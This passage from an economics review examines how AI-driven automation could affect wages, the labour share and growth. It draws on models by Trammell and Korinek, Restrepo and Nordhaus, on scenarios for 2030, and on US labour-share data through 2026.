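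| 55% | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises pay because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. In the middle column, pay peaks soon after machines can do half the tasks. When they can do 80%, the whole workforce works on the remaining fifth, and human work is no longer scarcer than machine work. Output is about 40% higher than at the 55% stage, but pay is more than 60% lower. With more machines, pay peaks later and at a much higher level.

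If enough tasks are always too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh find that wages can also fall before that point, when automation outpaces investment. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that in one of their scenarios, wages later rise above the return to capital and start growing again.

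New kinds of work might delay the collapse. Web development and data science, for example, are jobs that nobody had a century ago. But people would use the same mental and physical abilities for any new tasks, and Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines can match all of those abilities, they can do the new tasks too.

The prediction that wages rise at first is more reliable than the prediction of how low they end up. Past data show how much people and machines produce together, but not how much a person would produce in an economy where machines could do everything. With an elasticity of 0.5, two versions of the model can fit past data equally well but predict final wages that differ by a factor of four. Faster research would further improve the outlook for wages if it made both people and machines more productive, and Korinek and Suh find that automating productivity growth may raise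 the returns to both.

### Pay and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that AGI would not make human work worthless. Computing power would still be scarce, and each worker would free up the computing power needed to do the same job. If that computing power were worth $40 an hour in other uses, the worker could earn up to $40 an hour. No employer would pay more, because AI would then be cheaper.

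Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and logistics might be bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality might be supplementary. With enough computing power, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Output then grows in proportion to computing power, and human work adds a fixed amount. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

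The labour share therefore falls towards zero. If Nvidia's chips can run about 10 million AI workers, as Trammell and Korinek estimate, and their capacity keeps doubling every ten months, they could match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in about seven years. Ten years later they would be equivalent to 4,000 times the human workforce, so people could receive at most about 0.02% of income. This calculation is far too simple to be a forecast, since most jobs need physical work as well as computing, but the labour share could clearly collapse soon after AI became able to do everything.

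Pay would not collapse in Restrepo's model. If better software halved the computing needed for every job, each unit of computing would also produce twice as much, so average pay would stay the same. Workers would lose only if software for their own jobs improved faster than software for other jobs.

In Restrepo's model, total wages cannot be lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so they would not accept less outside it. This argument assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. In practice, workers in such a zone would also need land, buildings and lorries, and would have to outbid buyers in the robot economy for them. That is why Trammell and Korinek find that wages can fall. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects it to be limited, since AI would also help to expand the supply of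 energy and usable land.

The path to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If AI can already do a job but computing is too expensive, firms automate gradually, total wages rise steadily and workers have time to move to other jobs. If computing is plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough can eliminate a whole trade's work at once. The last people in a trade that machines cannot yet do may earn very high wages until a new program can do their work and their pay drops suddenly.

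Automated research improves the long-run outlook for wages. Restrepo adds a level of technology that multiplies everything the economy produces, including what people produce. If computing power grows by 30% a year and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3, then each year technology improves by 10%, output grows by 40% and pay rises by 10%. At that rate pay doubles about every seven years, even though the labour share still falls towards zero.

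Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate, so this model has no explosion. But in Davidson and colleagues' model, research and higher output both speed up the growth of computing power. An explosion that came only from better chips would raise wages only a little, while one that also improved general technology could raise them very quickly.

### Services that people want from people

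Some customers may care that a person does the work. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) distinguishes temporary obstacles to automation, such as regulation and lack of trust, from lasting reasons to prefer human workers. The lasting reasons include human connection, sport and the arts, religious practice, and human oversight of AI.

Even a small preference for human services could support high wages in a very rich economy. If output rose 100-fold and people spent 5% of their income on human work, average pay would be more than eight times as high as today, even though labour's share of income would have fallen from 60% to 5%. Average pay would fall below its current level only if people spent less than 0.6% of their income this way.

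Trammell and Korinek note that motors have replaced horses and sailboats in most of their old uses, but total spending on them has not approached zero. This is only partly encouraging for workers, because far fewer horses work today than in 1900, and a few expensive racehorses can keep total spending high.

Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers will protect much work. An AI therapist might know its patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. This argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result. It is much less persuasive for a football match or a funeral, where people are partly paying for the participants to be human, which no amount of computing can provide.

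Pay for this work would also depend on who could do it. Millions of former accountants could not all become professional singers, but many could look after children or older people. If the rich spent most of their income on a few stars, average pay could be high while most workers earned little.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Most of these models describe a distant future. Korinek and colleagues, in the paper that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, apply similar reasoning to the American economy over the next few years. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of workers. AI cannot do the work of everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. They assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and that a 1% rise in the price of using capital increases the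 supply of capital by 3%.

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how hard it is on workers. In the modest scenario, AI automates half of the work it is used for and helps people with the rest, and one new human task appears for every two it automates. In the extreme scenario, it automates 90% and creates no new tasks, and people who lose cognitive jobs find it much harder to enter other occupations.

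The model limits how much AI can speed up research, because the research budget is the same share of GDP with or without AI and new ideas do not make AI more capable. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually improve technology by about 10%, but by 2030 technology is only 0.6% better than it would have been without AI. Measured TFP still grows by 7.3% in the year to 2030, because AI does existing work more cheaply. The scenarios therefore illustrate automated production much better than they illustrate an explosion in research.

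| In 2030, compared with an economy without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average pay | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
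| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher but the labour share is a quarter lower, so total labour income barely changes. (Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.3%, while the paper's own table shows a rise of 0.5%.) Average pay is 9.7% higher for people who still have jobs, but unemployment has tripled. Practically all the additional income goes to the owners of capital.

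Cognitive workers' pay is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, slightly below its mid-2026 level, and they have 21.5% fewer jobs than in mid-2026. Their total earnings are 31% lower than they would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up this loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

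The effect on average pay depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. If a 1% rise in the price of using capital brought only 1% more of it, average pay in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If the economy could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, average pay would be 30.1% higher. Korinek and colleagues consider their middle value for this response fairly high for such a short period, but reasonable because companies can build data centres within a year or two and finance them from around the world.

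Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If their wages could fall freely, their pay would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If their wages hardly moved relative to other workers' wages, their pay would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios, lists criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

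Faster progress would not necessarily raise pay. A general rise in productivity would help both groups of workers, but cheap and capable robots would threaten the gains of electricians and cleaners. In the extreme scenario, these workers earn 34% more only because machines cannot do their work. The model leaves out such robots, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030.

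## How rising wages would speed up or slow down automation

Electricians' pay rises 34% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which would also make it more profitable to build machines that can do their work. If an electrician costs $100,000 a year, no firm will replace them with a robot that costs $120,000 a year. Once the electrician costs $134,000, the robot saves the firm $14,000 a year.

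Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk. In 1962 he argued that American manufacturers in the nineteenth century adopted labour-saving machines sooner than British manufacturers because labour was scarcer and more expensive in America, where workers could more easily get their own land.

*The Rise of the Machines* (Hémous and Olsen, 2022) presents a model of economic growth in which rising low-skill pay encourages automation. Companies can invent machines that replace low-skill workers, or new products, which create work for everybody. An earlier discussion paper version describes an economy that passes through three phases. While low-skill pay is low, companies automate little and the labour share stays constant. As pay rises, they put more research into automation, and low-skill pay then grows more slowly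 or even falls. Eventually low-skill pay grows again, though more slowly than skilled workers' pay.

### Evidence from patents and robot purchases

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) ran the best test so far in *Induced Automation Innovation*. They identified the types of machinery whose patents often mention robots, computer-controlled tools and similar equipment. Then they checked whether the companies behind these patents invented more when their customers' workers became more expensive.

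Makers of such machines sell them in many countries, and each company has its own mix of markets. The economists inferred this mix from where each company had patented before 1995, and used it to calculate the average wage its customers paid. The sample covers 3,236 companies, their patents from 1997 to 2011, and wages in 41 countries. Some comparisons are only between companies from the same country, because a German tax reform, for example, might change both German wages and German research budgets. Such a reform cannot explain why a German company invents more than other German companies when wages rise in its foreign markets.

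A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to 2% to 5% more automation patents about two years later. The same companies' other machinery patents hardly changed, so the result does not simply reflect a general rise in demand for machines.

Changes in policy had similar effects. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms made low-skill labour cheaper by cutting long-term unemployment benefits and deregulating temporary work, among other measures. Foreign companies with a tenth of their market in Germany increased their automation patents by 27% less between 2005 and 2010 than foreign companies with no German market. The gap narrowed after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, although the financial crisis makes those years hard to interpret.

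Higher pay for high-skill workers had the opposite effect, of about the same size. Skilled people program and maintain automated machines, so the machines become less attractive when these people cost more. A productivity explosion could raise everybody's pay, so the combined effect matters. In the study's nine main calculations, the two effects together change automation patents by between −0.6% and +2.4% for a 1% rise in all pay. There is therefore strong evidence that expensive low-skill labour encourages automation, but only weak evidence that a general rise in pay does.

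AI might reverse the second effect, because it can replace skilled workers as well as assist them. Hémous and colleagues leave this to future research, and their data end long before current AI systems appeared.

Other studies look at firms that buy robots rather than firms that invent them. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues, uses customs records to identify American manufacturers that imported robots between 1992 and 2021. A 10% rise in the minimum wage made a firm about 8% more likely to adopt robots. If 1 firm in 100 would have adopted them without the rise, about 1.08 in 100 would with it. The result held when the economists compared firms on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level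 jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economists did not measure what happened to the workers.

Freeman (2020) finds that minimum wages encouraged Chinese firms to buy robots between 2001 and 2012, and that one robot replaced about 15 workers on average. Yet firms with robots went on to employ more people at higher average pay, perhaps partly because they took business from competitors.

In the long run, higher wages could speed up automation more by encouraging companies to invent new machines than by encouraging them to buy existing ones. A firm can replace its welders with robots only once, but other inventors can improve on a new kind of robot. Hémous and colleagues simulated the effect of making the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers 10% smaller from 1995 onwards. The share of machinery patents that involve automation rose by 4.3 percentage points compared with what actually happened,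 and more than half of that increase came from companies learning from each other's inventions. The simulation ignores any effect of the extra automation on pay.

That effect could slow automation again. If machines cut low-skill wages by 10% and skilled wages stayed the same, the elasticities of 2 to 5 imply roughly 20% to 40% fewer automation patents.

### When a robot that can do any job would pay

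Trammell and Korinek apply the same reasoning to machines that could do all human work, as Robin Hanson did in 2001. Investors again choose between equipment for people and robots that replace them. Robots become worth building when

capital per worker > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Here α is capital's share of income before there are any robots, and θ is the amount of labour one unit of capital can replace. If α is 1/3 and θ is 0.01, it takes 100 units of capital to replace one worker, and the threshold is 50 units of capital per worker.

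If a unit is worth $10,000, a robot worker costs $1 million and the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. Suppose the economy has only $250,000 per worker, equal to three years of output. Each worker then produces about $83,000 a year and earns about $56,000. The other $28,000 goes to the owners of the equipment, a return of 11%. A robot would do $56,000 worth of work a year, a return of less than 6% on its $1 million cost, so nobody builds one. When capital per worker reaches $500,000, pay has doubled to $111,000 and a robot also returns 11%.

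Jones and Tonetti use the same comparison to determine when a machine takes over a task, but here it applies to every job at once. How soon the economy crosses the threshold depends on how fast capital per worker grows and how fast robots get cheaper.

| Growth of capital per worker | Years to the threshold if the cost of robots stays the same | If robots do 10% more work per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|
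| 2% a year | 35 | 6 |
| 20% a year | about 4 | 2.5 |

At today's growth rates, better robots would do much more than rising wages to bring the threshold closer. In a productivity explosion, the economy could reach it within a few years through investment alone. A surge in productivity that began in research could therefore lead to automated production, even if none of the research was about robots.

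A surge in output would give robots an advantage over workers only as people invested the extra output and the amount of equipment per worker rose. A general improvement in technology does not give robots this advantage by itself, because it raises wages and the return on equipment by the same percentage. Suppose output grew by 20% a year, the economy kept investing 21% of it, and 5% of capital wore out each year. Capital per worker would take about nine years to double, while output would double in about four.

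Rising wages help bring about automation, which then slows wage growth. Before the threshold, TFP growth of 1% a year raises wages by 1.5% a year, because workers also get more equipment. Past the threshold, the same TFP growth raises wages by 1% a year, because new capital can go into robots instead, and by less if robots keep improving.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody can yet buy a robot that does every job, at any price. The Chinese robots that each replaced 15 workers could do only a few factory tasks. High wages help existing machines spread and encourage inventors to develop new ones, but we can't predict from wages how long that will take. Trammell and Korinek conclude more modestly that if robots that do every job are possible at some cost, they will eventually become profitable in a growing economy, even without rapid progress in AI.

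### The Baumol effect

Rising wages can also hold growth back. The economist William Baumol pointed out that pay rises even in jobs that have not become more productive, because employers would otherwise lose their staff to jobs that have. His 1980s chapter *Information Technology and the Service Sector* gives the example of a violinist. Over three centuries, the number of watches a worker could make in a year rose more than a hundredfold, while the productivity of live violin playing probably did not even double. An orchestra still has to pay its violinists enough to keep them from taking other work, so concerts have become far more expensive compared with watches.

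When only some kinds of work become more productive, people can end up spending a growing share of their money on the rest. Suppose half of an economy's workers make watches and half give concerts, and watchmakers become ten times as productive. If people keep buying watches and concerts in the same proportions, 91% of workers end up giving concerts. Watchmaking is then only 9% of the economy, so the same rate of progress in it adds much less to growth. Aghion and colleagues describe growth as limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", and find that this limit can prevent an explosion even when AI automates research.

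As human work gets more expensive, the reward for automating it grows. A gramophone is a much better investment when a concert costs as much as a hundred watches than when it costs as much as one. The Baumol effect slows growth only while machines cannot do the expensive work, or people do not want them to.

### Why human research gets more expensive

Baumol thought that research itself suffered from this effect. New knowledge raises productivity elsewhere, which raises wages and makes research more expensive relative to other things firms could buy. Firms then do less research than they otherwise would, and productivity growth slows. Baumol and Wolff (1983), *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D*, had already studied this feedback. The chapter suggests that it might produce cycles, and cites the large year-to-year swings in American TFP growth between 1884 and 1969 as support. This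 is weak evidence, because recessions and measurement errors also cause such swings. The mechanism itself is sounder, and it explains why economists who measure research effort divide spending by wages.

Suppose a country spends 3% of GDP on researchers' pay. If higher productivity doubles both GDP and pay, that 3% still employs the same number of researchers, so the country can maintain its research, but growth alone doesn't fund any more of it.

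If output and wages both grow by 5% a year for ten years, a fixed share of GDP buys the same number of human researchers at the end as at the start. If the cost of machine research falls by 20% a year over the same period, that share buys 15 times as much of it. Automating research therefore creates a feedback loop that research by people does not.

Most research will need both people and machines for some time, so people will take up a growing share of research spending as machines become cheaper relative to wages. In Benjamin Jones's model, people start with two-thirds of that spending. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 0.5, people's share rises to 86% when machines become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and to 95% when they become 100 times cheaper.

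Baumol reports estimates that the share of computing budgets spent on people rose from about 20% to about 80% during the 1970s, as hardware became cheaper and programmers did not. He classed programming as a craft that would resist automation. Four decades later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a task can remain expensive human work for a long time and then be automated.

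Clinical trials may stay expensive for longer. If AI tripled pay across the economy, a trial that needed as many nurses and doctors as today would cost three times as much to staff. A drug company whose income had not tripled would run fewer trials, even if AI gave it more promising drugs to test.

### Pay at the AI companies

AI researchers have recently become extremely expensive. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each around 2014 (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*). In November 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) put Anthropic's cost at more than $100,000 per person per month. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees an average of £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) in 2025, two-thirds of it in shares, up from £1.1 million a year earlier (凤凰网, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*, 2026). That average includes sales staff, and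 researchers receive the most.

AI researchers' pay has risen mainly because their own work has become more valuable and few people can do it, rather than through the Baumol effect, by which progress in other industries raised violinists' pay. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary, argues that top researchers earn a "bottleneck premium". A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan in electricity and wear on chips, so a researcher who prevents one failure is worth a salary of several million yuan. Researchers could lose this premium if something else became the bottleneck.

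High pay has so far moved AI researchers between employers more than it has increased their number. Meta reportedly hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China can lead the training of a large model. More people will learn to do this, but to gain the experience they need access to thousands of chips, which only a few companies have.

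Money spent on staff could have bought computing power instead. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee and totalled about 46% of its revenue. But paying staff in shares uses less cash than paying salaries, and even very high pay is small compared with the more than $700 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. A shortage of staff probably slows research more than the cost of employing them does.

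High wages also give companies a strong reason to automate research. At $3.1 million a year, an employee costs about $12,000 per working day. An AI system that saved a tenth of the employee's time would be worth $1,200 a day, about twice what the median OpenAI researcher spent on AI in August 2026.

Whether companies can act on that incentive depends on how easily computing power replaces researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the source of the two conflicting estimates discussed earlier. If pay doubled relative to the price of computing, the higher estimate of 2.6 implies that companies would use six times as much computing power per employee. The lower estimate, which is effectively zero, implies that they would use no more and would pay the higher wages. The recent jump in pay could help to show which estimate is closer, but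 Whitfill and Wu's data stop in 2024. They also had to assume that salaries were always 40% of total pay, which becomes less safe as share awards grow.

Both estimates describe a period when AI did little of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models what happens as better technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of computing power, research could become 1% faster for every 0.5% fall in that share. Research could then keep speeding up without more researchers if each advance let AI take over enough of the researchers' remaining work to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

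If that happened, researchers' pay might keep rising until AI could do the last scarce tasks, and then fall while research went on accelerating. Falling pay alone would not show that this had happened because, as 宁 points out, pay also depends on how much cash the companies have to spend. If investors lost interest in AI, pay would also fall, but research would slow down.

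## What the record of wages and the labour share shows

Workers' share of American income has been falling for a quarter of a century and reached a record low in 2026, even though pay has soared at a few AI companies. Most of the fall came before generative AI existed, and economists still disagree about its cause, though the record low could be an early sign of machines taking over production.

### The fall since 2000

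The labour share in American business outside farming peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. In the third quarter of 2026 it was at a record low of 52.7%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

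The share therefore fell by about 2 percentage points in the four decades after its peak and by about 11 in the next quarter-century, mostly before the early 2010s. (The figure for 2000 comes from an older release, and the Bureau revises its past estimates, so these numbers are approximate.)

The latest drop in the labour share was unusually fast. The share was 53.8% at the end of 2025, a record low when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published it, and it fell another 1.1 points in nine months, compared with an average decline of about 0.4 points a year since 2000. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2% while hourly pay fell 0.1% after inflation, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

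AI has probably contributed little to the fall in the labour share so far. The labour share falls whenever firms' prices rise faster than their labour costs per unit of output, and oil prices had pushed up inflation that spring and summer. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment.

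*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) compares the United States with ten European countries and Japan. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose by an average of 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021, enough to take it from 60% to about 61%, though the average may hide declines in some of them. Firms in all these countries could buy much the same computers and robots, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the fall in the American labour share unless American firms used it very differently.

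### How the choice of measure changes the picture

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all American income. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The two figures differ partly because of self-employment. A self-employed plumber's income comes from both the plumber's work and the van and tools. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees and counts the rest as capital income. If the plumber makes $100,000 and an employee would make $70,000 for the same hours, the Bureau counts $70,000 as pay. The broader measure counts none of the plumber's income as pay. When self-employed people's incomes change, either measure can move even if nothing has changed for employees.

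Housing also affects the broader measure, which counts rent as capital income and includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. Higher rents therefore lower the labour share even when machines have not replaced any workers. The Bureau's measure leaves out owner-occupied homes, which is one reason Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considers it cleaner.

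Some output only replaces equipment that has worn out, so it adds to nobody's income. Suppose output is 100, pay is 55 and depreciation is 12. Labour's share is 55% of total output but 62.5% of net output, which is what remains after depreciation. If pay then falls to 52 and depreciation rises to 17, labour's share of total output drops by three percentage points, but its share of net output hardly changes. Servers and software go out of date much faster than buildings, so the AI boom will probably widen the gap between the two shares.

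Intangible capital, such as software and research, has a similar effect. American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013. If a company sells $100 million of goods and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to programmers who write software for its own use, its labour share is 60% under the old rules. The new rules count the software as another $10 million of output, which lowers the share to 54.5%. The statisticians revised earlier years in the same way, but companies now invest far more in software and research than they did in the 1960s, so the change made the long-run fall in the labour share steeper.

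Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing and measurement problems, and he treats his own figures as an upper limit.

### Explanations that predate generative AI

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews the main explanations for the decline: new technology, globalisation and the rise of China, the growing market power of large firms, weaker unions, and a workforce that is growing more slowly and is better educated. The published estimates of these effects add up to many times the actual fall.

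One reason is that the causes overlap. Suppose the labour share fell most in industries that bought many robots, and those same industries faced the most competition from Chinese imports. One economist might attribute the whole fall to robots and another to trade.

There is good evidence that automation played some part. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) use four decades of data on industries in many countries and find that automation reduced labour's share of the value that industries add. However, they infer automation from productivity gains that an industry made in several countries at once, and such gains could also come from better materials or management.

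Large firms seem to account for much of the fall in the labour share. In American manufacturing and retail, the median firm's labour share has risen even as the aggregate share has declined. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) reproduces this pattern with a model in which automating a task has a fixed cost, so large firms automate more when machines get cheaper. Cheaper machines can therefore cause a fall concentrated among large firms, which may be mistaken for an effect of market power.

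The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth instead to policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, and gives technology almost no role. Phillips quotes JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, who finds that returns on capital have been higher since the pandemic. That does not show which explanation is right, because either greater market power or more useful machines would have raised returns.

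AI could also lower the labour share without automating any work. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that data centres are drawing investment away from housing and factories, which employ many more people for the same amount of capital. He expects this to slow wage growth and possibly cause wages to fall.

### Could a smaller share have raised pay?

Autor and Kausik are more hopeful. They estimate that the falling labour share raised American wages and that a further fall would raise them again.

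Automation lowers the labour share but can raise output per hour, and hourly pay is the product of the two. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share that maximises hourly pay, and the resulting wage, depend only on the ratio of capital to labour. Automation raises pay while the labour share is above that level and lowers pay once it is below.

They conclude that the share is too high in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, raises pay by 2.4%. The share in their data fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added about 0.24 percentage points a year to wage growth, or 16% of the growth in real wages over the period. In the other countries, the share rose, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

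The estimated effect is implausibly large. For pay to rise by 2.4% when the labour share falls by 1%, output per hour has to rise by about 3.4%. By the Bureau's figures, the labour share has fallen by about 18% since 2000, which at the same ratio would have raised output per hour by more than 90%. Even at its average pace since 1947, output per hour would have risen by only 78% over those years, from all causes together. The comparison is only a rough check, because Autor and Kausik use a different series, in which the labour share fell much less.

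The estimate also depends on the units used for capital. In the simplest version of their formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1,

output per hour = TFP × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour share)

If there is $150 of capital for each hour of work and the labour share falls from 60% to 59.4%, output per hour rises by 3% and pay rises by 2%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, so that capital per hour is 0.15, the same fall in the share lowers output per hour by 1.1% and pay by 2.1%, even though only the unit has changed. Economists usually avoid this problem by measuring capital and labour relative to a base year. Autor and Kausik do this for TFP but not for capital per hour, so their estimate of 16% is not reliable evidence that the falling share raised wages. No economist seems to have published a detailed reply.

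Autor and Kausik's theorem also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling capital and labour doubles output, and competition, so that workers earn what an extra hour of work adds to output. They acknowledge that if firms' market power caused the fall in the labour share, it would lower wages directly, with no rise in output to compensate. Their estimate therefore applies only if market power was not a main cause, which is disputed.

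Pay can rise while the labour share falls. In Yango's model, AI lowers the labour share at any elasticity above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity exceeds 1 divided by the weight of ordinary capital in production. If that weight is one-third, AI raises wages and lowers the labour share at any elasticity between 1 and 3.

### How easily machines have replaced workers

Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. The largest review, published by Sebastian Gechert and three colleagues in 2022, covers more than 3,000 estimates, which average 0.9. The average falls to 0.3 after they correct for several problems, including journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others. Autor and Kausik's estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, though the second has a wide margin of error.

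Other estimates are higher. Nordhaus puts the overall elasticity close to 1. He finds an elasticity above 1 for information capital, such as computers and software, although the figure for equipment may have been below 1 since 2000. The economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman argued in 2014 that capital and labour were already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek reject this because it conflicts with direct estimates and because, if it were true, growth should have accelerated while the labour share fell.

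Task-based models can explain why the labour share fell even if the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity that low, growth in capital per worker should have raised the share by making labour the scarcer input. In these models, adding machine capacity for tasks that are already automated does raise labour's share, because those tasks become cheap, but automating more tasks lowers it. The share stays constant when the two effects balance and falls when the second is larger.

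### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was about to make growth explode. In his model, machines improve by 10% a year, the number of workers is constant, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. Wages take off too, although almost all income eventually goes to capital.

He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In the model, this happens when capital receives about 80% of income. The 2017 draft of his paper tests for six signs that an economy is approaching that point.

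| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | unclear, close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | no |
| Rising capital share | yes, but about a century from 80% |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | no |
| Information capital a growing part of all capital | yes, but more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use computers | no |

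The sixth test addresses the complaint that statisticians overlook improvements in digital technology. If the computers businesses bought were much better than the statistics indicate, industries that use them should show unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no broad pattern of such gains.

Nordhaus (2021) is the published version. A forum post about it, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two other signs, faster wage growth and rapidly falling prices for capital. Wage growth was slowing, and prices for capital other than computers were falling only slowly.

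Trammell and Korinek reported in September 2025 that unpublished work by one of them had extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of the growth that automated production would bring, in which machines build more machines.

Nordhaus counts all income that is not pay as capital income. By that measure, capital's share is now 47.3%. At the pace he projected, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would not reach 80% until about 2096.

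Investment has changed more. In 2024 Americans spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment, less than 2% of GDP. By the summer of 2026, net imports of large computers alone had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023, according to Roytburg. Information capital may therefore do better on Nordhaus's test when economists next update it. But part of the increase reflects higher prices, and companies may be buying more computers than they will need.

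### What each position predicts

The three positions on growth imply different combinations of TFP, pay and labour share.

| | Research leads | Human tasks hold growth back | Production leads | United States so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | rises sharply | changes little for decades | may not change | 0.8% in 2025, no acceleration |
| Labour share | roughly stable | falls slowly | falls quickly | down about 0.4 points a year since 2000 |
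| Average pay | grows as fast as technology | grows slightly slower than output per worker | may rise, stagnate or fall | up 0.7% in a year, against 2.4% for output per hour |

The American figures best fit the view that human tasks are holding growth back. They support it only weakly, because they would look much the same if AI had had no effect and large firms had gained market power.

The data on wages and the labour share give even less support to the idea that automated production is already growing rapidly. If it were, the labour share would fall because output was growing unusually fast. So far the share has fallen without a lasting acceleration in output, so capital has gained partly at workers' expense.

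### Why calm data cannot rule out a sudden change

Nordhaus dates the singularity by extending past trends in a straight line. But in his own model, the economy grows at an ordinary pace for decades before growth accelerates, so an economist who applied the same tests in the model's early years would also have placed the singularity too far in the future.

AI could also change the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Starting from today's income shares, the standard formula implies that for capital to receive 80% of income, the effective number of machines per worker would have to rise about 1,800-fold at an elasticity of 1.25, but only 6.5-fold at an elasticity of 5. A breakthrough that made machines much better substitutes for people could therefore cause capital to reach that share decades sooner, and it could not be predicted from past data.

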